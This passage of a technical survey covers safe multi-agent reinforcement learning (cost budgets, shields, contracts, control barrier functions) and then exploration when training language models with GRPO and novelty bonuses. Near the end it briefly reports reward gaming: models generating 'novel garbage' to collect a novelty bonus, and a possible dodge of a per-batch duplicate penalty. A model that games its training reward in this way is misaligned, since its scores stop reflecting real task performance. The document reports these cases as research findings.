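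The proof assumes exact advantages for every state and action, and a safe starting policy. In practice, MACPO estimates the advantages, replaces the largest divergence with an average over sampled states, and uses linear approximations of reward and cost. The experiments also started from unsafe policies.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, the constant $\nu^i$ is 39,600. The locomotion experiments limited each agent's average divergence to 0.0065. Even if the largest divergence stayed within that limit, the bound would allow one agent's update to add 257 to the discounted cost. That cost can't exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at this step size, and the evidence for MACPO comes from its experiments.

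The second method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, keeps the sequential updates but uses a multiplier instead of solving a constrained problem for each agent. It replaces the trust region with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20% in one update. If the old probability was 0.5, there is no incentive to raise it above 0.6. Clipping avoids MACPO's computations with a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the method takes less computing time on most of the hard tasks but doesn't guarantee that hard constraints are met. In the published pseudocode, the multiplier restarts at zero whenever an agent begins its update. Gu and colleagues then take five gradient steps, which they acknowledge may be too few early in training.

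They tested both methods on simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents, with five seeds per task. A four-legged "ant" walks down a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step in which it is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has fallen over. A "half-cheetah" has to keep its distance from moving bombs. The cost limits were 0.2 for the ant and 5 for the half-cheetah, in episodes of 1,000 time steps.

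MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both quickly brought costs down to about zero, while three methods without constraints kept exceeding the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the ant tasks it beat MAPPO, its unconstrained counterpart. Neither method beat HAPPO, another unconstrained algorithm, on any task. Gu and colleagues published these results as curves, so later comparisons are a better source of exact figures.

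### Methods that have overtaken them

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) lets agents warn each other about risks. Each agent predicts whether it is about to incur a cost. If the risk is high enough, it uses a shared memory to tell its teammates its situation, its intention and whether it will give way. The table gives averages over a set of locomotion tasks with speed limits, each run with three seeds. "Best safe return" is the highest return at any checkpoint where the team met its limit.

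| | Best safe return | Highest cost during training | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no limit) | 866 | 855 | 525 |
| MACPO | 738 | 79 | 6.9 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 231 | 12.3 |

Co2PO earned 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its highest cost during training was more than 100 times as large. Patel and Truong describe this as an intentional relaxation to promote exploration. The relaxation makes sense in a simulator, but MAPPO-Lagrangian would be the better choice for robots that learn on a real warehouse floor.

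SafeDiSTL addresses the shared-load problem. It defines the cost as the worst violation so far in the episode, so the team incurs a new cost only when that maximum rises. It divides each increase among the agents according to how strongly each one's action affected the safety margin. If the maximum rises by 0.2 and the three robots' effects are in the ratio 6:3:1, their costs are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06, which average 0.2. The multiplier still depends on the undivided team cost.

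With one obstacle in the way, SafeDiSTL delivered the load without touching it in 35.6% of episodes, compared with 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and none for MACPO. With three obstacles, the lead was much smaller, at 3.5% against 2.2%. In a traffic-control task, all three methods almost eliminated overloading of the central zone, but SafeDiSTL kept 71% of the unconstrained traffic flow, compared with 48% for MACPO and 42% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. SafeDiSTL needs to calculate how each action changes the rest of the episode, which is difficult when objects make contact. It also measures only the size of an agent's effect, so a robot that pushes the load away from the obstacle can get as much blame as one that pushes it closer.

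Shmueli and Shperberg's method, CA-MAMBA, needs fewer real steps because it trains the policies mostly in a learned simulator. After 100,000 steps, it had a lower cost than both of Gu and colleagues' methods in 23 of 24 combinations of StarCraft map and cost limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needed ten to twenty times as many steps to match CA-MAMBA's cost and win rate. With 50 times as many steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian did better on both measures in 18 of the 24 combinations. The learned simulator underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in two of the tasks, so CA-MAMBA sets its multiplier from the costs of real episodes.

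These three papers don't compare their methods with one another. None of the methods pays agents a bonus for novelty.

### Adding an exploration bonus

A cost limit can stop a team from exploring at all, since agents that stand still rarely collide. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, combine the Lagrangian method with a novelty bonus. Their method, E2C, builds on a constrained version of MAPPO. When the bonus is added to the task reward, the objective is in effect

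$$J_R + \psi J_{\text{int}} - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

with $\psi = 0.3$ in the locomotion tasks. The bonus comes from visit counts in one domain and from nearest-neighbour distances in the others. With individual limits, each agent has its own multiplier, and with a team limit there is one for everyone.

Suppose an unfamiliar spot gives a distance-based bonus of 1.61, or 0.48 after weighting, and going there carries a 20% chance of a collision with a cost of 1. The expected penalty is $0.2\lambda$, so the trip is worthwhile until the multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds 2.4. When the team is within its cost limit, $\lambda$ falls and the bonus leads the agents to explore again. The team may therefore use up its budget on exploration instead of reducing harm as far as possible. *CEM*, an earlier paper by Yang and Spaan, similarly limits cost while a single agent with no task maximises the entropy of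 the states it visits.

Aydeniz and colleagues argue against the more common practice of rewarding policy entropy, because random actions can cause collisions even in places the agent knows well. They ran each method ten times in six environments:

- In the rover task described earlier, with teams of 6 to 10, the cost counts collisions.
- In three small games, three agents face a learning adversary, again with a cost for collisions. Here E2C agents learned from the bonus alone, without the task reward.
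- The ant and half-cheetah tasks use the same kinds of hazard as Gu and colleagues' experiments.

With the rovers, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO and incurred half the cost. The conference version, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), claims that the method reduces unsafe behaviour by up to 50%, which seems to be based on this result.

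The reduction is relative to a method that ignores cost, so it doesn't show that exploration makes agents safer. Constrained MAPPO without the bonus had a slightly lower cost than E2C in one rover task, but it earned much less reward. In two of the games, its agents learned to avoid collisions by staying still, so they failed the task. The bonus mainly helps agents still solve the task under a cost limit. In the locomotion tasks, E2C also had lower costs than the constrained baselines. Aydeniz and colleagues didn't test the bonus without a limit, so the harm it causes by itself is unknown.

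Team limits worked better than individual ones as the number of rovers grew. For a fair comparison, each rover's individual limit was the team limit divided by the number of rovers. If the team's cost is the sum of the rovers' costs, the individual limits are stricter, because a rover that needs to take more risk can't use the others' unused allowance. That could explain part of the difference. In the games against an adversary, the two kinds of limit mostly gave similar results.

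### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

E2C finds out that a place is dangerous by incurring costs there. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show that a single agent can avoid exceeding its limit at all if it starts with a policy that it knows to be safe. The agent treats each uncertain reward as higher than its estimate and each uncertain cost as higher too:

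$$\bar r = \hat r + \alpha_r \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}, \qquad \bar c = \hat c + (1 + H|S|)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state at a given step of the episode, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $Z$ is a logarithmic factor. The agent picks the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

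Suppose the cost limit is 25. Policy A has an estimated return of 50 ± 10 and an estimated cost of 20 ± 8. Its cost could be as high as 28, so the agent rules it out. Policy B has an estimated return of 40 ± 15 and an estimated cost of 15 ± 6, so it passes with a pessimistic cost estimate of 21. If more data narrows the uncertainty in A's cost to ± 4, A passes too.

Despite this caution, the agent can still collect data if the safe policy's cost is below the budget. If the safe policy costs 15 and an uncertain one costs at most 45, the agent can use the uncertain one in a third of its episodes and keep its average cost at or below 25.

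Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses has an expected cost within the limit. The total reward the agent misses by not knowing the best policy grows only like the square root of the number of episodes. This loss increases as the safe policy's cost approaches the limit, because the agent can explore less without exceeding it.

The method is far from practical. With 100 states and 10 steps per episode, the factor in front of the cost margin is 1,001. Even without $Z$, the margin for one action drops to 0.1 only after about 100 million tries. A team has far more joint states, which would make this worse. The ActSafe experiments described earlier applied the same idea with neural networks, but for a single agent.

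If the agent knows only that a safe policy exists, Liu and colleagues' second algorithm starts with a stricter limit and gradually relaxes it. The net excess cost then stays below a constant however long training lasts, though episodes under the limit can offset those over it. For cases where the limit itself is uncertain, *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) suggests using the optimistic end of the range when faster learning is worth some risk, and the pessimistic end otherwise.

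### What a limit on expected cost leaves open

A limit on average cost can still allow rare disasters. If a bridge collapse has a cost of 1,000 and the limit is 25 per episode, a policy may cause a collapse in up to 2.5% of episodes. If each unsafe step instead has a cost of 1 and a collapse ends the episode, the collapse adds only 1 to the total, less than two scrapes against a wall.

The multiplier also responds poorly to rare events. Suppose a collapse has a cost of 50,000 and happens in one episode out of 1,000. The expected cost is 50 per episode, twice the limit, but 90% of 100-episode batches contain no collapse. In those batches the measured cost is zero, so the multiplier goes down.

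Some limits are stricter than cost budgets. Kushwaha and colleagues describe limits that must hold at every step, such as the maximum force a robot's joints can withstand. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Their method restricts the agent's actions so that this limit holds throughout training, provided the probabilities of danger are known.

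Most multiplier methods also allow violations during learning. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that if the multiplier grows more slowly than linearly with training time, the average cost eventually meets the limit. They note that this doesn't bound the number of episodes that exceed the limit. They also construct a case in which the learned model can't detect an unsafe action. The multiplier then grows forever, but the policy stays unsafe because the model doesn't indicate how to reduce the cost.

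A cost budget limits only the harms that someone has included in the cost. These can include harms that the task reward ignores, which EFXPLORER's constraint on task return misses. In Gu and colleagues' half-cheetah tasks, getting too close to a bomb has a cost, but hitting the corridor walls has none. A robot could therefore hit the walls in every episode and stay within its budget, and a novelty bonus could reward it for finding new ways to hit them.

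## Blocking unsafe actions before they are taken

A cost budget still lets an agent take a harmful action and learn from the result. A shield sits between the agent and the environment and blocks the action before it is taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

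### Two robots in a one-lane corridor

To build a shield, a designer needs a safety rule and a model of what each action can lead to. Suppose two robots drive towards each other in a one-lane corridor, and the rule is that they must not collide. In the model, each robot moves 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can't reverse. At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, changing its speed by at most one, and then moves at the new speed.

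Say that three empty cells separate the robots and both are moving at speed 1:

| | Robot 2 brakes | Robot 2 holds | Robot 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 brakes** | safe | safe | safe |
| **Robot 1 holds** | safe | safe | crash at the next step |
| **Robot 1 accelerates** | safe | crash at the next step | crash now |

If one robot holds its speed and the other accelerates, they cover $1 + 2 = 3$ cells and end up face to face without touching. A shield that looked only one step ahead would allow this. But the faster robot can then brake only from speed 2 to 1, so it hits the other robot at the next step whatever either of them does.

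The shield therefore needs to know the set of states from which the robots can stay safe forever, called the winning region. To find it, an algorithm starts with $W_0$, all the states that don't break the rule, and repeatedly removes those from which safety can't be kept:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some joint action keeps every possible next state in } W_k \,\}$$

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are the winning region. The shield blocks every joint action that could lead out of it. In the corridor, a robot at speed $v$ travels another $v(v-1)/2$ cells while braking to a stop, so the gap must be at least the sum of the two robots' braking distances. This distance is one cell at speed 2 but would be 45 cells at speed 10, where a shield that checked only a few steps ahead would let the robots get too close to stop in time.

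### One shield for the team or one per agent

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) first used a central shield in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. It receives the state and every agent's chosen action. The shield replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises the agents it corrected. In the corridor, it allows all six safe joint actions. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, and on their grid maps they couldn't compute a central shield for more than two agents.

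Their second design, factored shielding, divides the map into areas and gives each area its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise it stays where it is. Larger maps need more shields, but each shield stays small. According to *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the shields don't share information across borders, so they reject valid moves and agents get stuck there.

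Both designs require agents to communicate their choices before they act. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement by giving each agent its own list of allowed actions, such that every combination of listed actions is safe. The six safe joint actions in the corridor can't all be kept this way. The algorithm starts from one safe joint action and adds actions for one agent at a time, as long as every new combination is safe:

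- If it starts with both robots holding their speed, each robot may end up braking or holding, which gives four joint actions.
- If it starts with robot 1 braking and robot 2 accelerating, robot 1 must always brake and robot 2 may do anything, which gives three. Robot 2 then has the right of way.

Each agent also has to work out the shield's current state from its own observations. In the experiments, every agent could see the robots' relative positions. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), by the same three researchers, covers the case where agents observe different things.

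| Shield | What it must observe | How computation grows | Useful actions it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The full safety-relevant state and all chosen actions | Exponentially with the number of agents | None that the model shows to be safe |
| Factored | Agents in its area, and requests to enter or leave | With the number of areas and the agents allowed in each | Valid moves across borders |
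| Decentralised | A description of the situation that every agent can compute | Exponentially, since it starts from a central shield | Safe joint actions that require agreement |

In a grid world where two agents had five actions each, Melcer and colleagues' central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the decentralised version allowed 22.07. The loss looks small on average because the agents are far apart in many states. Most of it occurs when they are close together, which is also when they most need to coordinate.

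### Collisions with and without shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tried to prevent collisions on four grid maps by raising the penalty for them. Agents trained with independent Q-learning still didn't reliably avoid collisions, and on two maps they stopped reaching their targets. There were no collisions with either a central shield or factored shields, and the central shield usually helped agents learn better routes. On the map with the longest optimal route (18 steps), agents averaged 28 steps with a central shield, 30 with factored shields and 43 with no shield. On another map, the unshielded agents were slightly faster.

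They also tested factored shields with four agents in two navigation tasks, over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the agents had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. With shields, they had none, but they earned less reward in the second task.

Melcer and colleagues' agents also had no violations with decentralised shields, and their returns were mostly close to those with a central shield. The difference from unshielded agents was largest in a task with momentum where agents could see relative positions but not speeds. When agents started from random positions, those without shields averaged 116 violations per 100 test episodes and a return of 33, while those with decentralised shields had a return of 81. The shields could infer speed from changes in position, which the agents could not do.

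### Contracts between agents

The most cautious separate shields allow an action only if it is safe whatever the other agents do. In the corridor, holding speed is unsafe if the other robot accelerates, so each robot may only brake. This leaves one of the six safe joint actions.

In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use contracts to recover more of them. Under a contract, each agent guarantees that it will follow a rule and can assume that the others will follow theirs. For example, if robot 1 guarantees that it will brake, robot 2 may accelerate.

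An earlier method, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), put the agents in an order and let each rely only on the guarantees of those before it. Adalat and colleagues allow two agents to rely on each other. To make sure that this isn't circular reasoning, they check the whole contract at once:

1. The agents' guarantees must together imply the team's safety rule.
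2. An algorithm finds a set of states in which no guarantee has been broken and each agent has a list of allowed actions. Every combination of listed actions must lead to another state in the set.
3. The starting state must be in the set.

The guarantees then combine by induction. The team starts in the set, and every allowed joint action keeps it there, so no agent ever breaks its guarantee. The agents don't need to communicate during an episode if each can work out its own list from the contract and its observations.

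One of the six test tasks resembles the door task from earlier sections. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without a contract, either holder could step off its plate at any time, so the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways. The runner can go through if the holders guarantee in a contract that they will stay on their plates.

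A program searches for valid contracts before training. In a task where cars follow one another, it searched 12,001 candidates and certified 22. During training, a selection rule switches between the certified contracts to find one that earns a high team reward, adding a bonus for contracts it has tried less often. The rule can therefore explore without ever using an unsafe contract.

Adalat and colleagues ran each setting with three seeds. Teams using contracts earned more reward than teams using ordinary separate shields wherever those shields could be used, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team with a shield. Ordinary separate shields couldn't enforce the team's rule in three of the six tasks.

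The safety proof assumes that every agent sticks to its list. Suppose robot 2 accelerates because robot 1 has guaranteed to brake. If robot 1's brakes fail and it keeps its speed, a crash is unavoidable. The most cautious shields would have required both robots to brake, which would have left enough room to stop even if one of them failed to. The contract lets the robots move faster by giving up this margin.

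The robots must also agree on which contract applies. If each thinks the other has guaranteed to brake, both may accelerate and crash. Adalat and colleagues switch contracts only between episodes, when the agents can communicate. They didn't test what happens when an agent breaks its guarantee.

### Shields that allow some risk

If brakes sometimes fail, no action may be completely safe. A probabilistic shield instead limits the risk of each action, which Pranger and Könighofer calculate as

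$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the lowest probability of harm that the agent can achieve from $s'$ onwards. If an action leads to a state with $\rho = 0.01$ nine times out of ten and otherwise to one with $\rho = 0.3$, its risk is $0.009 + 0.03 = 3.9\%$. A shield with a 5% limit allows it, and one with a 3% limit blocks it. When every action is over the limit, the shield allows only the least risky.

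Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that had to deliver a package in gusty wind. With a limit of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. With a limit of zero, it had to take a long detour around the buildings and earned less.

Small risks can still add up. In another of their examples, an agent makes four decisions, each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. A shield with a 10% limit allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose the safe action afterwards. If the agent takes the risky action all four times, its chance of disaster is $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$.

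Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this by making the remaining risk allowance part of the state. When the agent acts, it divides its allowance $q$ among the possible next states so that

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s') \le q$$

where a disaster uses up an allowance of 1. With an allowance of 10%, the risky action uses $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, which leaves nothing for the case where the agent survives. It then has to play safe for the other three decisions, so the total risk stays at 10%.

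### Shields learned from data

These shields depend on known transition probabilities. The August 2026 method by Brorholt and colleagues estimates them while the agent learns, starting with only a list of possible transitions. It counts how often each transition occurs, turns the counts into a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes, by default using the pessimistic end of each range.

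Early in training, almost every action looks too risky, so the shield allows only those that look about as safe as the safest one. It may then keep blocking harmless actions because it lacks data on them. To address this, Brorholt and colleagues have the agent explore in 5% of steps by picking at random from all its actions, including blocked ones. Without this, agents tended to stop exploring once the shield had approved one route, and in two of the five tasks they missed better routes.

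The agent is unprotected during these steps. In most of the tasks, it still had about as few violations during training as an agent whose shield knew the true probabilities. All the tests involved a single agent, and a team would much more often have at least one agent unprotected.

The tests also showed that a shield may have to look many steps ahead. In one task, the agent chose between two roads that each took 100 steps. When the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent took the road with the higher reward, and 40% of its episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In a task where the agent flew near a gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

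*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, proposes a method for learning a team's shield without a given model or safety rule. The learned shield significantly reduces violations, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a shield computed from a correct model does.

### Control barrier functions

For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function instead of a list of states. This is a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when the state $x$ is safe and negative when it is not. The robot may choose only motions $u$ for which

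$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to danger, the more slowly $h$ may fall, and at $h = 0$ it may not fall at all. If the robot always obeys the inequality, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative. When a learning agent proposes a motion that breaks the inequality, a filter typically replaces it with the closest motion that doesn't.

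Suppose two robots in a corridor are $d$ metres apart and must stay at least 1 metre apart, so $h = d - 1$. If they drive towards each other at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, the inequality becomes

$$v_1 + v_2 \le \alpha\,(d - 1)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, their combined speed can be up to 2 metres per second when they are 5 metres apart, but only 0.5 when they are 2 metres apart.

The robots can split this limit equally, so that neither needs to know the other's speed. The same approach works for a team of any size on an open floor. For robots at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$ that must stay a distance $D$ apart, let $h_{ij} = \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert^2 - D^2$, and have robot $i$ choose a velocity $u_i$ that satisfies

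$$2\,(p_i - p_j) \cdot u_i \ge -\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,h_{ij}$$

for every other robot $j$. Adding robot $j$'s matching inequality gives $\dot h_{ij} \ge -\alpha h_{ij}$, so no two robots ever get closer than $D$. Standing still always satisfies the inequalities, so a robot never runs out of allowed motions.

This proof assumes that robots can change their velocity instantly. If they can't, $h$ has to include their braking distance, and finding a suitable function becomes harder. An equal split also rules out some useful motions. At 5 metres, a robot may drive at only 1 metre per second even if the other is parked.

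### Novelty bonuses under a shield

A state that the shield always blocks has a visit count of zero, so its novelty bonus never shrinks. An agent rewarded only on arrival never receives this bonus, but one that plans ahead using predicted bonuses will keep trying to reach the state.

An agent that uses the upper confidence bound favours actions with a low count $N(a)$. If the system counts only the actions that the agent carries out, a blocked action's count stays at zero and the agent keeps proposing it. In a team that counts joint states, if the system never allows two robots on the weak bridge together, that state stays novel however often each robot crosses alone. CMAE avoids part of this problem because it chooses its goals from states that the team has already visited.

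A post-shield can also lead an agent to learn to make unsafe proposals. Suppose a robot proposes to enter a blocked corridor, and the shield instead sends it down an unexplored aisle, where the robot earns a novelty bonus of 0.7. If the learning algorithm credits this bonus to the proposal, the robot learns to propose entering the corridor. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the robot carried out. Melcer and colleagues do this and also train the agent on a second version of the step, in which the proposed action gets a penalty of 10. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the novelty bonus that the agent expects.

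A pre-shield prevents the agent from choosing blocked actions. For agents that plan ahead, the designer can also set the predicted bonus for blocked states to zero. If the shield is learned from data and later allows one of these states, the designer should restore the bonus, because the state is new to the agent.

An agent may also learn to rely on the shield. Suppose a shield always replaces "accelerate" with "brake" near a corridor. If the agent learns only from the actions it carries out, it never learns that accelerating there is dangerous. If it attributes the result to the action it proposed, and isn't penalized for being overridden, the two actions look equally good. In both cases, it might accelerate if someone removed the shield. Melcer and colleagues' agents that couldn't observe their own speed would be especially prone to this, since they depended on the shield to know when to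 slow down.

The safest remedy is to keep the shield after training. A designer who wants to remove it could penalise corrections during training and then test the policy in a simulator with the shield off. The experiments described here don't show how well this would work, because they tested agents with their shields still on. The agents also explored without novelty bonuses, so the experiments don't measure how strongly such bonuses would draw an agent toward a blocked state.

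### Errors in the model or the rule

A shield guarantees safety only within its model of the world, which may be wrong. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they got the models for their small test environments right. In the corridor, the model assumes that a robot can always slow down by one unit of speed per step. On a wet floor, the robot might not be able to, and the shield would then allow joint actions that lead to a crash.

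The rule can also leave out a goal. The corridor rule forbids collisions but doesn't require the robots to get anywhere. Because they can't reverse, they could enter from opposite ends, stop safely in the middle and stay there forever. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can help with such goals by blocking states from which they can no longer be reached. Here, it would keep the second robot out of the corridor until the first had left.

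## Exploration when the agents are language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probabilities for the next token are its policy. In maths and coding tasks, a program usually checks the finished response and returns a reward if the response is correct.

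A pretrained model already solves some problems, so it can learn even from a sparse reward. But random actions are nearly useless to it, because even if it picked only 1% of its tokens at random, about one 1,000-token response in 23,000 would be free of random tokens. Models therefore explore by sampling tokens from their own probabilities, which gives a different response each time.

Most of the methods below build on an algorithm called GRPO. It samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

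$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one response out of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and the others get −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### How training narrows a model's answers

The usual measure of how much a model still explores is the entropy of its next-token probabilities, averaged over its responses:

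$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

The entropy of a choice between two tokens is 0.69 nats when they are equally likely and 0.056 when one has a probability of 99%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which point it had stopped exploring.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain why this happens. Rewarding a token that was already likely concentrates the probabilities further, while rewarding a rare one spreads them out. Training mostly rewards tokens that were already likely, so entropy falls. Across their runs, performance $R$ depended on entropy $H$ as $R = -a e^{H} + b$, which implies a ceiling of $b - a$ once entropy reaches zero. They restricted updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe*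 (2025), the documentation for their code, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on seven maths benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 38.6 to 40.6.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model can improve without giving up entropy, contrary to what the earlier formula suggests. They added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on a maths competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, so entropy alone is a poor guide to a model's performance.

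A more direct test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For example, the original model might solve each of two problems in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. The trained model then scores higher at $k=1$ (45% against 5%), but the original scores higher at $k=128$ (99.9% against 50%).

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems at $k=128$ before reinforcement learning than after it. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the original model solved on another benchmark, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning behind it.

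The narrowing can also spread from solved questions to unsolved ones. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that the trained model gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions than the original model did in the same number of attempts. GRPO's reward gives no update for a question the model has never solved, but one network answers every question, so becoming more certain about solved ones also affects the rest.

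Not every training run has this effect. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) trained three small models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. All three improved at both $k=1$ and $k=64$. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose curves sometimes crossed only at larger $k$.

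### Counting final answers

Visit counts are little use for whole responses because almost every response is new. Song and colleagues count only final answers, and a model gave fewer than 50 different ones per question on average. They use the usual visit-count bonus, $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times training has produced that answer to that question. They multiply the bonus by a weight and add it to the advantage. They apply it only to the reasoning tokens, so that the model can't earn it by attaching an arbitrary final answer to the same reasoning.

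The exploration bonus helped models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect this is because models repeatedly return to wrong answers. The checker always grades a given answer the same way, so there is no reason to retry a wrong one, but the bonus keeps rewarding models for doing so.

They therefore subtract a constant. If it is 0.5, an answer earns 0.5 the first time, 0 the fourth time and −0.3 the 25th time. This version improved test results for both models they trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, with three seeds each.

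Another version ignores history and penalises an answer for each copy of it in the current batch. On unsolved questions, eight attempts contained an average of 5.39 distinct answers, compared with 4.81 for GRPO and 4.86 for the historical count. This version gave better results at large $k$ by the end of training, but it solved fewer training questions. A model can avoid the penalty by giving the same eight distinct wrong answers in every batch.

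### Training a separate explorer

Punjwani and Goldblum want novelty in the reasoning itself. They apply random network distillation to the model's internal activations, averaged over the response. Like Böhmer and colleagues with their central agent, they give the bonus to a policy that nobody will use after training:

1. A copy of the model, the explorer, trains with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + r_{\text{long}}$$

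where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or −1 and $r_{\text{long}}$ penalises responses close to the length limit.

2. The system collects the explorer's correct solutions, discards any that repeat themselves or run too long, and keeps the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. A student, which starts from the original model, learns to imitate these solutions. It then trains with DAPO on correctness alone.
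4. The full method repeats this over several rounds, with several explorers in parallel and a falling $\lambda$.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct response with a novelty of 0.4 earns a reward of 1.2, while a wrong response earns −1 regardless of its novelty. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the novelty bonus to wrong responses too, training became unstable, because a model could increase its reward by generating "novel garbage".

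These are the average scores of Qwen3-1.7B on five maths benchmarks:

| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.4 | 73.8 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3 | 76.2 |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 |
| Explorers and students, several rounds | 51.8 | 83.0 |

Except for the longer DAPO run, each trained version used 300 reinforcement learning updates, not counting the short imitation stage. The ranking was the same for two other models.

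Adding the bonus directly to DAPO made the model slightly worse at maths than DAPO alone. It also pushed scores on tests of general abilities, including knowledge and following instructions, below those of the original model. The maths reward doesn't measure these abilities, so nothing in training corrects the damage.

It isn't clear how much of the student's gain comes from novelty. The published tables don't include an explorer trained without the bonus, and imitating short, correct solutions might help by itself. But replacing random network distillation with a nearest-neighbour bonus lowered the one-round score from 48.9 to 47.4, which suggests that the kind of exploration matters.

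### Other bonuses, and cases where they failed

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting responses by hashing a numerical summary of each one. Most responses fell into the same or neighbouring bins, so the counts said little about novelty. They then used the model's own surprise at its response:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q), \qquad \tilde r = r + \omega \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\, \alpha B\right)$$

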